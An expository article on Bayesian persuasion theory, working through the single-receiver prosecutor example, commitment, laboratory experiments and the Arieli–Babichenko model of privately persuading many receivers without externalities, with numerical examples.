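# Bayesian persuasion of many receivers without externalities

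## Persuading one receiver by committing to what will be revealed

Bayesian persuasion is a branch of economic theory about influencing people through the information they get. An informed party, the sender, wants other people, the receivers, to act in a certain way, but cannot pay them or give them orders. Instead, the sender commits in advance to a rule for what the receivers will learn about some unknown fact, and they draw their own conclusions. In the version with many receivers and no externalities, which Itai Arieli and Yakov Babichenko developed, each receiver says yes or no and cares only about that choice and the fact, while the sender cares about which combination of receivers says yes. This work builds on the single-receiver theory, which Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011).

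The unknown fact is the *state*. Sender and receiver start with the same *prior*, the probability they give to each possible state. The sender chooses a *signaling scheme*, a rule that assigns to each state a *signal* or a lottery over signals. The receiver knows the rule. After seeing the signal, she forms a *posterior*, her updated probability for each state. By Bayes' rule, this is the probability that the state holds and the signal appears, divided by the total probability that the signal appears. She then takes the action that is best for her given that posterior.

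### The prosecutor and the judge

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor faces a judge. The defendant is guilty with probability 0.3, and both know this. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she is willing to convict when she thinks the probability of guilt is at least one half. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses the investigation, including whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness. The law then requires him to report the full outcome.

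With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, since the probability of guilt is 0.3, which is below one half. With an investigation that always uncovers the truth, she convicts 30 percent of the time. The prosecutor's best investigation leads to more convictions than either, and has two possible outcomes, g and i. If the defendant is guilty, the outcome is always g. If he is innocent, it is g with probability 3/7 and i with probability 4/7.

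Take 100 defendants. Thirty are guilty, and all thirty produce g. Seventy are innocent, and 3/7 of them, which is again thirty, produce g as well. A judge who sees g is therefore looking at a group of sixty in which exactly half are guilty. In symbols:

Pr(guilty | g) = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

After the signal g, the judge is indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and she convicts. After i, she is certain the defendant is innocent and acquits. She therefore convicts 60 percent of defendants, even though she knows that 70 percent of all defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

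The judge does no better by ignoring the prosecutor. If she acquits everyone, she is right in 70 cases out of 100. If she follows the signals, she is right in about 30 of her 60 convictions and all 40 of her acquittals, which also makes 70. The prosecutor therefore keeps the whole gain without making her worse off.

He cannot produce g for innocent defendants any more often than this. If he did so half the time, g would appear in 65 cases out of 100, with only 30 guilty defendants among them. The posterior would be about 0.46, and the judge would acquit everybody. More generally, let p be the prior probability of the state that favors the sender, and let q, which is above p, be the lowest posterior at which the receiver will act. The sender can then give the favorable signal in the bad state with probability at most p(1 − q) / ((1 − p)q). This maximum is the receiver's *persuasion level*.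 It is 3/7 for the judge, and it is lower for receivers who are harder to convince.

### Posteriors and recommendations

The judge's posterior probability of guilt is 0.5 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4, so its average is 0.3, the same as the prior. A sender can spread out a receiver's beliefs but can't change their average, because under any investigation, the probability that the defendant is guilty and a given signal appears, summed over all signals, equals the prior probability of guilt.

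Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that Bayes' rule imposes no other limit, so some scheme can produce any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior. In that scheme, the probability that a state produces a given signal is the posterior probability of the state after that signal, times the overall probability of the signal, divided by the prior probability of the state. For an innocent defendant and the signal g, this is 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7, or 3/7.

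The best scheme can therefore be found geometrically. The prosecutor's payoff, graphed against the judge's posterior, is 0 below one half and 1 from one half upward. By mixing two posteriors, he can reach any point on the straight line between the corresponding points of the graph. The highest such line above the prior of 0.3 runs from posterior 0 (payoff 0) to posterior one half (payoff 1), and its height at 0.3 is 0.6, the prosecutor's best expected payoff. The upper envelope of all these lines is the *concave closure* of the payoff, and the sender gains from persuasion exactly when it lies above the original graph at the prior.

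The sender loses nothing by replacing a long forensic report with a single word, "convict" or "acquit". Suppose two different signals both lead the judge to convict. If the sender merges them, her posterior after the merged signal is a weighted average of the two old ones. Expected utility is linear in probabilities, so an action that was best at both old posteriors is still best at their average, and she convicts in the same cases as before. The sender can keep merging signals until only one per action is left, and each signal is then a *recommendation* to take that action. A scheme is *persuasive* if the receiver does best to follow whatever it recommends. With two actions, the sender only has to decide, for each state, how often to recommend the one he wants.

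At 0.5 the judge is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then does what the sender prefers. This assumption matters little in theory, because the prosecutor can lower 3/7 slightly, giving the judge a strict reason to convict, and lose almost nothing. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024), in *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion*, drop the assumption. They show that in finite models the sender's equilibrium payoff stays the same as long as every action that is best at some belief is the only best action at some other belief. This condition holds in all but exceptional cases.

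### Can real senders commit?

Suppose the prosecutor could write the report himself after learning the truth. He would write g even when the defendant was innocent. The judge would expect this, so she would learn nothing from g and would acquit everyone. Economists call this *cheap talk*, communication in which messages don't directly affect anyone's payoff, aren't binding, and can't be verified. In the classic model of Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982), the sender can still convey some information when the two sides' interests are close enough. The prosecutor can't convey any here because he wants a conviction in every case. Without the ability to commit beforehand, his conviction rate falls from 60 percent to zero.

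The theory relies heavily on the sender's commitment, and the usual objection is that real senders cannot bind themselves in this way. A company that has just seen a bad test result, for example, would like to hide it. Kamenica and Gentzkow concede that the assumption is strong, but reply with cases in which something outside the sender's control enforces the commitment. Under *Brady v. Maryland*, a US Supreme Court ruling, prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favors the accused, and they will volunteer the rest anyway. Schools adopt coarse grading policies. Major medical journals consider a randomized trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone, and the US drug regulator receives the design of a drug trial ahead of time.

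Registered trials are probably the best of these cases, since the procedure is public before there are any results to hide. *Brady* is a weaker case than it looks, because the prosecutor must also control which evidence comes into existence. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that he would have to report an unexpected witness even when the testimony hurt him. They also point out that the gain with commitment is an upper bound for senders who cannot commit, because no other form of communication between the same two parties gives the sender a larger gain.

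Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, study how much of the commitment assumption a sender needs. They split it into three parts: the receiver knows which test the sender ran, the sender discloses everything the test showed, and the sender cannot fabricate results. They keep only the third. In their example, a product is good with probability 1/2, and the buyer adopts it if the posterior probability that it is good is at least 3/4. A committed seller uses a test that a bad product passes with probability 1/3, and the buyer adopts with probability 2/3. Suppose instead that the seller runs a hidden number of tests and shows only the result he likes, with an even chance after each test of being able to run another. In equilibrium he uses a stricter test, which a bad product passes with probability 1/5. One pass taken at face value would raise the buyer's posterior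 to 5/6. But the buyer knows that the seller may have tried several times and that a bad product gets at least one pass with probability 1/3, so the posterior is exactly 3/4. The buyer therefore adopts with probability 2/3, as under commitment.

This works whenever the sender can always run at least one test and the receiver has some response that would punish an unexpected disclosure. The second condition holds whenever the sender ranks the receiver's actions the same way in every state. Arieli and Stewart show only that such an equilibrium exists, and they cite work by Dai, Fudenberg and Pei in which the sender sometimes cannot get the full payoff under a stricter notion of equilibrium.

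If the sender can forge results, his commitment has to come from repeated dealings. Arieli and Stewart point to models in which a sender who has only cheap talk gets the commitment payoff, at least approximately and under some conditions, because he wants to protect his reputation. *Credible Persuasion* (2022) assumes a weaker form of monitoring, in which a sender can cheat undetected as long as the overall frequency of each message stays the same. The prosecutor could change which defendants get g while keeping the total at 60 percent, but he would gain nothing, because every conviction is worth the same to him. In *Persuasion in the Long Run* (2025), which treats two states and two actions, the one-shot optimum remains best for a sufficiently patient sender in some settings, and full disclosure is better in others.

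Repetition also gives the receiver bargaining power. *Information Bargaining* (2025) includes a version in which the receiver moves first and announces that she will ignore all signals unless the scheme gives her at least a certain payoff. Under the prosecutor's favorite scheme, the judge would lose nothing by ignoring the signals, since she is right 70 percent of the time whether she listens or not, so it is unclear why she would accept that scheme year after year. This question doesn't arise in the one-shot model because the prosecutor moves first. That assumption seems reasonable for a sender who meets each receiver once, but much less so for one who meets the same judge every week.

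### Persuasion in the laboratory

*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2021) reports an experiment that varied the sender's degree of commitment. A ball is drawn from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earns $2 for guessing its color, and the sender earns $2 if the guess is red. The sender's best scheme therefore reports "red" for every red ball and for half of the blue ones. Senders set their scheme with sliders, and the receiver saw it. The scheme then produced the message with a known probability of 20, 80 or 100 percent; otherwise the sender could secretly revise it after seeing the ball. In half of the treatments senders could send any message, and in the rest they could withhold the color but not misstate it. The experiment had 384 students in 24 sessions, each with 25 paid rounds and random rematching between rounds, and the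 analysis uses the last ten rounds.

To measure how much information senders gave, Fréchette and colleagues computed the correlation between the ball's color and the guess that a perfect Bayesian would make. The correlation is 0 if the sender reveals nothing, 1 if the sender reveals everything, and 0.5 under the sender's best scheme.

| Messages | Commitment | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
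| Unverifiable | 20% | 0 | 0.00 |
| Unverifiable | 80% | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Unverifiable | 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Verifiable | 20% | 1 | 0.90 |
| Verifiable | 80% | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Verifiable | 100% | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Stronger commitment made senders more informative when they could lie and less informative when they could not, as theory predicts. A preference for honesty alone is unlikely to explain both effects. Senders also departed from their announced schemes when they could. At 80 percent commitment with unverifiable messages, the announced schemes scored 0.43 for informativeness, while the schemes senders switched to after seeing the ball scored 0.02.

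The sizes did not match the theory. At full commitment the two kinds of message should give the same number, but they gave 0.34 and 0.77. Fréchette and colleagues trace much of this gap to what they call commitment blindness. In the 80 percent treatments, about 30 percent of strategies with unverifiable messages and 33 percent with verifiable ones were, at both stages, what a sender with no commitment power would choose. Such a sender always says "red" if lying is possible and reveals the color if it is not. We cannot tell from the experiment whether these people misunderstood commitment, misjudged the receivers or just copied their later choice into the earlier stage.

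Receivers were not perfect Bayesians either. The 2019 version of *Rules and Commitment in Communication* reports a simpler treatment with 70 subjects, two messages and full commitment. Receivers guessed red 57 percent of the time when the posterior was above one half and 11 percent when it was below. Most followed a fairly consistent cutoff, but the cutoffs differed from person to person. Facing such receivers, the sender still does best by hiding some information, but a little less than the theory prescribes.

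Experience helps senders choose better strategies. Nguyen (2017), in a study also titled *Bayesian Persuasion*, gave senders two red cards and three blue ones to place in red or blue envelopes. A computer picked one envelope, and the receiver, who had seen how the sender filled them, guessed the color of the card inside. The experiment had 84 subjects, four possible strategies and 80 paid rounds with feedback. Receivers behaved as predicted in 91 percent of rounds, and the share of senders choosing the best strategy rose to about 70 percent. In an earlier pilot with six strategies and only 16 paid rounds, senders chose roughly at random.

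Nguyen's "best strategy" differs slightly from the textbook one because receivers may not guess red when the two colors are equally likely. If the sender puts both red cards and two blue ones in red envelopes, a red envelope appears in 80 percent of draws, and the receiver's posterior probability that the card is red is exactly one half. With only one blue card in a red envelope, that probability rises to two thirds, but a red envelope appears in only 60 percent of draws. Using two blue cards does at least as well as using one only if receivers guess red at least three quarters of the time when the odds are even. According to the 2019 version of the Fréchette study, they did so only about half the time, both in Nguyen's experiment and in a separate one by Au and Li. At that rate, the sender gets a red guess in 40 percent of rounds with two blue cards, compared with 60 percent with one if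 receivers follow the stronger evidence.

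## The model with many receivers and two actions

If a seller earns the same amount on every sale, he can design a separate scheme for each of three potential buyers, treating each one as the prosecutor treats the judge. But when his cost per unit falls as he sells more, his profit depends on which combination of buyers says yes, so he has to plan his messages to them jointly.

Arieli and Babichenko circulated their model of this problem as a working paper in 2016 and published the final version, *Private Bayesian persuasion*, in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2019. In a seminar with the same title, Arieli (2017) presented the best schemes for three kinds of sender: one who values each extra adopter more than the last, one who counts only the number of adopters and values each extra one less, and one who just needs a large enough majority. The abstract of the published paper omits the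 majority case but adds results for more than two states and for some receivers who affect one another.

Computer scientists began studying the model before it was published. *Algorithmic Aspects of Private Bayesian Persuasion* (Babichenko and Barman, 2017) keeps the original's two states, while *Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities* (Dughmi and Xu, 2016) allows any number of states.

### Players, payoffs and order of moves

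There are n receivers, and each chooses action 1 (adopt) or action 0 (decline). The state is good or bad, and everyone starts with the same prior probability p, strictly between 0 and 1, that it is good. Receiver i's payoff is u_i(state, own action), so the other receivers' actions don't affect her. The function u_i can differ across receivers, so some can be harder to convince than others.

The sender's payoff is V(S), where S is the set of receivers who adopt. V can give some receivers more weight than others and can be higher for particular combinations. The only restriction is that V is *monotone*, meaning that adding a receiver to S never lowers the payoff.

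In *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion* (Haghtalab, Qiao and Yang, 2024), for instance, V is the profit of a seller who earns 1 per unit and pays 0.5 × √k to produce k units. His profit is 0.50 from one sale, 1.29 from two and 2.13 from three, so the second sale adds 0.79 and the third adds 0.84. Babichenko and Barman's lobbyist needs a certain number of politicians to support his proposal for it to pass, so his V is 0 below that number and takes its full value once he reaches it.

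The events unfold in this order:

1. The sender publicly commits to a signaling scheme.
2. Chance draws the state, and the sender observes it.
3. The scheme generates one signal per receiver, and each receiver sees only her own.
4. Each receiver updates her belief and chooses an action.

The scheme assigns to each state a joint probability distribution over lists of signals, one for each receiver. Because the distribution is joint, the signals sent to different receivers can be correlated even within a given state.

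As with the judge, the sender can merge signals until only recommendations are left. He can do this for one receiver at a time, because merging receiver 1's signals doesn't change what receiver 2 sees or believes. Dughmi and Xu point out that a receiver who gets a persuasive recommendation does best to follow it even if the other receivers ignore theirs. So in each state, a scheme is a lottery over sets of receivers. The sender draws a set S, recommends that everyone in S adopt, and recommends that everyone else decline.

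### Deriving the persuasion level

Take a receiver who wants to adopt in the good state and decline in the bad one. Let g_i be what she gains by adopting rather than declining when the state is good, and let l_i be what she loses by adopting rather than declining when it is bad:

g_i = u_i(good, 1) − u_i(good, 0)

l_i = u_i(bad, 0) − u_i(bad, 1)

Both numbers are positive. Let x_i be the probability that the scheme recommends adoption to her in the good state, and y_i the probability that it does so in the bad state. The state is good and she hears "adopt" with probability p × x_i. The state is bad and she hears "adopt" with probability (1 − p) × y_i. By Bayes' rule, her posterior after "adopt" is

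Pr(good | adopt) = p x_i / (p x_i + (1 − p) y_i)

She follows the recommendation if this posterior times g_i is at least the remaining probability times l_i. Both sides have the same denominator, so it cancels and leaves

p x_i g_i ≥ (1 − p) y_i l_i

Solving for y_i gives the most often that the sender can recommend adoption in the bad state:

y_i ≤ [p / (1 − p)] × [g_i / l_i] × x_i

This limit is highest when x_i = 1, so that the receiver always hears "adopt" in the good state. Since y_i is a probability, it also can't exceed 1. Her persuasion level is therefore

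a_i = min{1, [p / (1 − p)] × [g_i / l_i]}

The first factor is the prior odds of the good state. The second is the ratio of her gain from a correct adoption to her loss from a mistaken one. For the judge, the gain and the loss are equal, so her persuasion level is the prior odds, 3/7.

The formula matches the earlier one, which used the lowest posterior q at which the receiver acts. Here q equals l_i / (g_i + l_i), so (1 − q)/q equals g_i / l_i. In Haghtalab and colleagues' equivalent condition, the receiver adopts if the probability of the bad state is at most g_i / (g_i + l_i). Their footnote deriving this threshold from payoffs has the loss in the numerator where the gain should be.

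If the second factor is large enough, a_i reaches 1. With a prior of 1/3, this happens when g_i is at least twice l_i. Such a receiver would adopt on the prior alone, so the sender can always recommend adoption to her, which gives her no information.

Babichenko and Barman interpret a_i as the maximum probability with which the sender can "lie" to receiver i. The word "lie" is a little misleading, because the receiver knows the scheme and has already allowed for the bad cases in which she will hear "adopt".

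### Reducing the problem to the bad state

Suppose a persuasive scheme sometimes recommends declining in the good state. The sender can instead recommend adoption to everyone in the good state and leave the scheme unchanged in the bad state. Hearing "adopt" is then at least as strong evidence of the good state as before, because x_i is now 1 and y_i is the same, so receivers still follow that recommendation. A receiver who hears "decline" now knows that the state is bad, so she declines. The sender's payoff is unchanged in the bad state, and in the good state it is V of the whole group, which is at least as much as he got from any smaller set.

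The sender often gains in the bad state too. If he recommends adoption to receiver i in only half of the good cases (x_i = 1/2), he can recommend it in the bad state with probability at most a_i/2. Always recommending adoption in the good state (x_i = 1) raises this limit to a_i.

We can therefore limit attention to schemes that recommend adoption to everyone in the good state. The sender's expected payoff is then

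p × V(everyone) + (1 − p) × (expected V(S) in the bad state)

He can't affect the first term, so only the lottery in the bad state remains to be chosen. Let μ(S) be the probability that exactly the receivers in S hear "adopt" when the state is bad. The sender solves the following problem:

maximize Σ μ(S) V(S) over all sets S

subject to Σ μ(S) = 1, every μ(S) ≥ 0, and, for each receiver i, the total probability of the sets that contain i is at most a_i

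The total probability of the sets that contain receiver i is her *marginal*. The sender chooses one joint distribution over sets of adopters, with a cap on each marginal. An earlier version of the Babichenko and Barman paper, *Computational Aspects of Private Bayesian Persuasion* (2016), credits Arieli and Babichenko with proving that these caps, together with the rule for the good state, are enough to make every receiver obey. Since V is monotone, the sender can raise every marginal to its cap without lowering his payoff. If receiver i's marginal is below a_i, he can add her to some of the sets that leave her out.

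The maximum is the concave closure of V at the point (a_1, …, a_n). According to *A Population's Feasible Posterior Beliefs* (2022), this method is usually applied to functions of posteriors, as it was for the prosecutor. Here V is a function of a list of recommendation probabilities. Each set S corresponds to a list with a 1 for every receiver in S and a 0 for every other receiver. The sender averages over these lists, and the i-th entry of the average must not exceed a_i.

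The problem is linear in the probabilities μ(S) and has only n + 1 constraints besides nonnegativity. However, the number of sets S doubles with each extra receiver, from 8 with three receivers to more than a million with twenty.

The reduction also holds when the sender's payoff depends on the state as well as on who adopts, because only his payoffs in the bad state affect his choice. It doesn't require every receiver to prefer adopting in the good state, and Dughmi and Xu work through the other types. If a receiver prefers to adopt in both states, the sender always recommends adopting, and if she prefers to decline in both, he can never recommend it.

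The remaining receivers want to adopt only in the bad state. For example, a broker who earns a commission on every trade may have some clients who want to buy on good news and others who want to sell short on bad news. The two states swap roles for the short sellers, so the broker always tells them to trade when the news is bad, and their caps apply when it is good. The broker then solves two problems of the same form, one for each state.

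### An example with three receivers

Suppose a product is good with probability 1/3, so the prior odds that it is good are 1/2. Each of three buyers loses 1 by adopting a bad product, and they gain 1.6, 1 and 0.4 respectively by adopting a good one. Multiplying each buyer's ratio of gain to loss by the prior odds gives persuasion levels of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2.

Suppose there are 30 products, 10 good and 20 bad. The sender says "adopt" to all three buyers for the 10 good ones. The table shows what happens if the sender also uses each buyer's full persuasion level on the bad ones.

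| Receiver | Gain if good | Loss if bad | Persuasion level | Bad products recommended, of 20 | Posterior after "adopt" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.8 | 16 | 10/26 ≈ 0.38 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 10/20 = 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 | 4 | 10/14 ≈ 0.71 |

To check the last row by hand, put receiver 3's numbers into Bayes' rule:

Pr(good | adopt) = (1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.2) = (5/15) / (7/15) = 5/7

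At this posterior, her expected gain from adopting is 5/7 × 0.4 = 2/7 and her expected loss is 2/7 × 1 = 2/7. She is indifferent, so she adopts. If the sender recommended five bad products to her instead of four, her posterior would fall to 10/15, and the expected loss of 0.33 would outweigh the expected gain of 0.27.

Without information, nobody adopts, because the prior of 1/3 is below even the 0.38 that receiver 1 requires. If the sender reveals the state, all three receivers adopt a good product and none adopts a bad one, for an average of one adopter per product. With the scheme in the table, a good product gets three adopters and a bad one gets 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.5 on average. The overall average is 1/3 × 3 + 2/3 × 1.5 = 2, twice the average under full disclosure.

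This average doesn't depend on how the sender correlates the recommendations, but the probability that a given number of buyers adopt does. Suppose that in the bad state he chooses each buyer's recommendation independently. Then all three buyers adopt a bad product with probability 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.08, and none of them adopts it with probability 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.08.

He could instead recommend adoption to receivers 1 and 2 with probability 0.3, to receivers 1 and 3 with probability 0.2, to receiver 1 alone with probability 0.3, and to receiver 2 alone with probability 0.2. The marginals are again 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, but now the three receivers never all adopt a bad product, and at least one always does. No receiver could tell the two schemes apart from her own recommendations, however many she saw. A seller who earns a fixed amount per sale is indifferent between the schemes, while one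 who gets paid only if all three receivers buy prefers independent draws. The best lottery depends on V.

### Assumptions behind the caps

Dughmi and Xu argue that anyone who accepts commitment, a common prior and receivers with no private information has already accepted most of the model. The rest is the general problem of persuading several people, restricted to two actions and no externalities. This seems right for their version, which allows any number of states, but the simple caps need further assumptions.

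With more than two states, a single number may no longer describe how far the sender can persuade a receiver. Suppose a product is good, mediocre or terrible with equal probability, and a buyer gains 1 from a good one, loses 1 from a mediocre one and loses 2 from a terrible one. The sender can recommend all the good products along with either all the mediocre ones or half of the terrible ones, or something in between. He therefore has to plan for all the states together.

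V must also be monotone. According to *On the Tractability of Public Persuasion with No Externalities* (2019), the earlier studies of this model all focus on monotone objectives, which suit a seller who can always supply one more customer. But suppose the seller in the three-receiver example has a single unit in stock, and earns 1 if exactly one buyer orders it and nothing otherwise. If he recommends a good product to everyone, he earns nothing when the product is good, so his expected payoff is at most 2/3, the probability that it is bad. He does better by always advising receivers 2 and 3 to decline, which they would do anyway, and using receiver 1's full persuasion level, which earns him 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.8, or about 0.87.

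Without monotonicity, the sender also has to check that receivers want to obey when he recommends declining. Dughmi and Xu leave this constraint out because a monotone sender is no worse off when it fails. If a receiver would rather adopt, he can recommend adoption to her instead. They note that their method of computing the best private scheme still works for other objectives once they restore the constraint.

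*Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (Vurankaya and Topcu, 2026) calls the assumption that ties go to the sender standard, but it looks more demanding here than it did with one judge. A sender who uses every cap makes every receiver with a persuasion level below 1 indifferent after "adopt". In principle he can avoid these ties with as little loss as the prosecutor could. When the state is bad, he recommends adoption to nobody with a small probability ε, and otherwise uses his original lottery. Every marginal then falls below its cap, and if V is 0 when nobody adopts, he loses only a share ε of his payoff in the bad state.

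In practice he would probably want a larger margin, because a receiver ignores him if he exceeds her cap even slightly. Suppose receiver 3's true gain is 0.38 and he thinks it is 0.4. Her persuasion level is 0.19, but he recommends bad products to her with probability 0.2. She then ignores his recommendations, even for good products, and her chance of adopting is zero instead of the roughly 0.47 he expected. If he had used 0.19, it would have been 0.46. Even a sender who knows the payoffs exactly can't count on indifferent receivers to adopt, as the laboratory experiments showed.

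The receivers must also learn about the state only from the sender. Vurankaya and Topcu give the example of an online platform whose customers consult a review site before they buy. The platform observes only whether a customer bought, not what she read.

Suppose receiver 2 also reads a review that is positive with probability 0.8 if the product is good and 0.4 if it is bad. After "adopt" her posterior is 0.5, as in the table. A positive review then raises it to 2/3 and she adopts, while a negative one lowers it to 1/4 and she declines. Her chance of adopting falls from the cap of 2/3 to 0.4. The sender would do better to tell her nothing, because a positive review alone raises her belief from the prior of 1/3 to exactly 0.5. She would then adopt after every positive review, which happens with probability 0.53.

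With outside information, the sender has to choose which reviews his signal should be strong enough to overcome, and a persuasion level doesn't determine that choice. Even with one receiver and a known review site, finding the best scheme requires solving a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem that includes yes-or-no choices. If the sender doesn't know how the review site works, he can learn about it from repeated purchases. For a single receiver, Vurankaya and Topcu design an algorithm whose average shortfall per round, compared with a sender who knows the site, shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T^(1/4) over T rounds, so halving the shortfall takes about sixteen times as many rounds.

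## What the assumption of no externalities removes and what it leaves

Because the model leaves out externalities, a receiver's persuasion level depends only on the prior and on her own gains and losses, so the sender can calculate it without knowing anything about the other receivers. Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti (2019), in *Persuading Voters*, argue that this assumption lets researchers focus on how the sender coordinates the receivers' actions, and *Public Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) calls this coordination the key problem. The argument is that the assumption removes the question of which equilibrium the receivers will play and reduces what the sender has to compute. The first reason is much stronger than the second.

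### Why receivers can ignore one another

When receivers' actions affect one another's payoffs, a signaling scheme creates a game among them. To predict what they will do, we need an equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no receiver gains by changing only her own. Some games have several equilibria, and the sender may do well in one and badly in another.

Without externalities, following a persuasive recommendation is a *dominant strategy*, meaning that it is best for a receiver whatever the others do. The receivers' game therefore has exactly one equilibrium unless there are ties, which the sender can avoid with almost no loss of utility.

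Receivers also don't have to guess what the others believe. *Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion* (2021) describes the beliefs that can affect a receiver's action in a game with externalities. Her first-order belief is about the state, her second-order belief also covers the other receivers' first-order beliefs, her third-order belief covers their second-order beliefs, and so on without end. Without externalities, only her first-order belief matters, and with two states it is a single number.

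The saving in computation is smaller. With externalities, a receiver who hears "adopt" has to consider every group that might adopt with her, so each set S enters her constraint with its own payoff. Without externalities, only her marginals matter. But the sender still has to choose a lottery over 2^n sets, and some versions of the problem remain very hard. Castiglioni and colleagues prove that with public signals, the best scheme for winning an election is hard to approximate within any factor, even without externalities. They say the assumption only "partially" removes the computational difficulty.

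The model still applies when receivers affect one another's payoffs, as long as each receiver's *gain from adopting* doesn't depend on what the others do. In *Information Design*, Bergemann and Morris (2019) give an example in which each of two firms gets an extra payoff z whenever the other one invests. Neither firm can influence whether it receives z, so z has no effect on what either firm does. Similarly, a shop owner may benefit from her neighbor's renovation, provided that her own renovation would bring in the same extra profit whether or not the neighbor renovated.

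### Additive objectives

With receivers' payoffs separated, only the sender's payoff V links one receiver to another. In the simplest case V is *additive*: receiver i is worth a fixed amount v_i to the sender if she adopts, and V(S) is the sum of these amounts over everyone in S. If y_i is the probability that receiver i hears "adopt" in the bad state, the sender's expected payoff in that state is

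Σ μ(S) V(S) = v_1 y_1 + v_2 y_2 + … + v_n y_n

The left side sums over sets of receivers, and the right side sums over individuals. Each y_i has its own cap a_i, and raising one y_i doesn't require lowering another. The sender therefore has n separate problems, each identical to the prosecutor's, and solves them by setting every y_i to a_i.

In the three-receiver example, suppose the sender earns commissions of 1, 2 and 5 from the three buyers. They adopt with overall probabilities 0.87, 0.67 and 0.47, so he expects to earn about 4.53 per product (0.87 + 1.33 + 2.33). He could earn the same amount by assigning each buyer to a separate agent, even if the three agents never spoke to one another.

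The split also works with more than two states. The caps are then no longer single numbers, but each receiver's constraint still involves only her own recommendations. The split requires private channels, because a public signal gives every receiver the same information.

In *Bayesian Persuasion with Externalities*, Shaki, Gan and Kraus (2025) write that private persuasion without externalities always reduces to independent problems with one receiver each. This is true only if the sender's payoff V is additive, since otherwise the sender also cares which recommendations coincide. So in the private model, any difficulty beyond the one-receiver problem comes from how V depends on the combination of receivers who adopt.

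### Two investors

Suppose a project is good with probability 1/3. Each of two investors gains 1 by investing if the project is good, loses 1 by investing if it is bad, and gets 0 by staying out. The prior odds that the project is good are 1/2 and the gain equals the loss, so both persuasion levels are 0.5. The sender tells both to invest when the project is good. When it is bad, he tosses a coin to decide whether to tell both to invest or both to stay out.

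The two investors hear "invest" with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, and their posterior is then 1/2. Investing has an expected payoff of 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, the same as staying out. They break ties in the sender's favor, so both invest with probability 2/3. Investor 1 doesn't need to know whether investor 2 received or understood the message.

Now suppose the sender uses the same scheme, but the project needs money from both investors, so that a lone investor loses 1 even if the project is good. If investor 1 expects investor 2 to obey, she faces the same gamble as before and is willing to invest. There is therefore still an equilibrium in which both invest with probability 2/3. But if she expects investor 2 to stay out, she would lose 1 in either state by investing, so she stays out too. The same is true for investor 2, which gives a second equilibrium in which neither ever invests.

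More information doesn't remove the second equilibrium, because each investor stays out if she expects the other to, even when the sender reveals that the project is good. Suppose investor 1 thinks that investor 2 will ignore an "invest" recommendation with probability d. If the project is good, investor 1 then expects a payoff of 1 − 2d from investing instead of 1. She obeys only if the sender says "invest" in the bad state with probability at most (1 − 2d)/2. Even a small doubt of d = 0.1 lowers this limit from 0.5 to 0.4, and with d above one half she never invests.

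To estimate d, investor 1 has to consider how likely investor 2 thinks investor 1 is to invest, which depends on what investor 2 thinks investor 1 believes about investor 2. This brings back the infinite chain of beliefs, even though each investor still has only two actions and the project has only two states.

### Coordination by the sender and coordination among receivers

The investors who need each other's money want to match each other's choices, but no receiver in the model without externalities does. In that model, "coordination" means only that the sender chooses which receivers hear "adopt" together, and he may well prefer that they don't hear it together.

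In the first version of the example, suppose the sender earns 1 if at least one person invests. When the project is bad, he can toss a coin to decide which of the two investors to tell to invest. Each still hears "invest" in half of the bad cases, so both still obey. Somebody now always invests, so the sender's payoff rises from 2/3 to 1, while each investor's expected payoff stays the same.

A sender who cares directly about the combination of receivers' actions has what Bergemann and Morris call an *intrinsic* reason to correlate them. He has an *instrumental* reason if correlation makes receivers more willing to follow his recommendations. Bergemann and Morris place Arieli and Babichenko's model among those with only intrinsic reasons.

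Their example of an instrumental reason has two firms and a government that wants as much investment as possible, so its objective is additive. The good and bad states are equally likely. A firm that invests earns x in the good state and loses 1 in the bad one, and it gets an additional e, which may be negative, if the other firm invests too. The government recommends investment to both in the good state. In the bad state, let y be the probability that a given firm hears "invest" and r the probability that both do. A firm obeys if

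y ≤ x + (1 + r)e

If e is 0, r disappears and the cap on y is simply x. If e is positive, a higher r raises the cap, so the government should always send both firms the same message. If e is negative, it should recommend investment to both as rarely as possible. With x = 0.4, the highest values of y are:

| Extra payoff e when both invest | Both firms always hear the same | Never both told to invest in the bad state |
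|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| −0.1 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

For negative e, Bergemann and Morris assume that x is above one half, but under that assumption their solution gives a negative probability that neither firm invests. The solution is correct when x + e is at most one half, as it is here.

In the rows with externalities, the government cares about correlation even though its objective is additive. A researcher who saw it send identical messages could not tell whether the reason was the government's objective or the firms' payoffs. Without externalities, the only possible reason is the government's objective, V.

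### When receivers do affect one another

One objection to assuming no externalities is that most group decisions have them. *Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games* (Morris, Oyama and Takahashi, 2020) lists currency attacks, bank runs and political revolutions, in which each person's choice depends on how many others join in. Drivers slow one another down, and committee members usually care about what the committee decides. Ordinary products can also have externalities. For example, a messaging app is worth more to someone whose friends use it.

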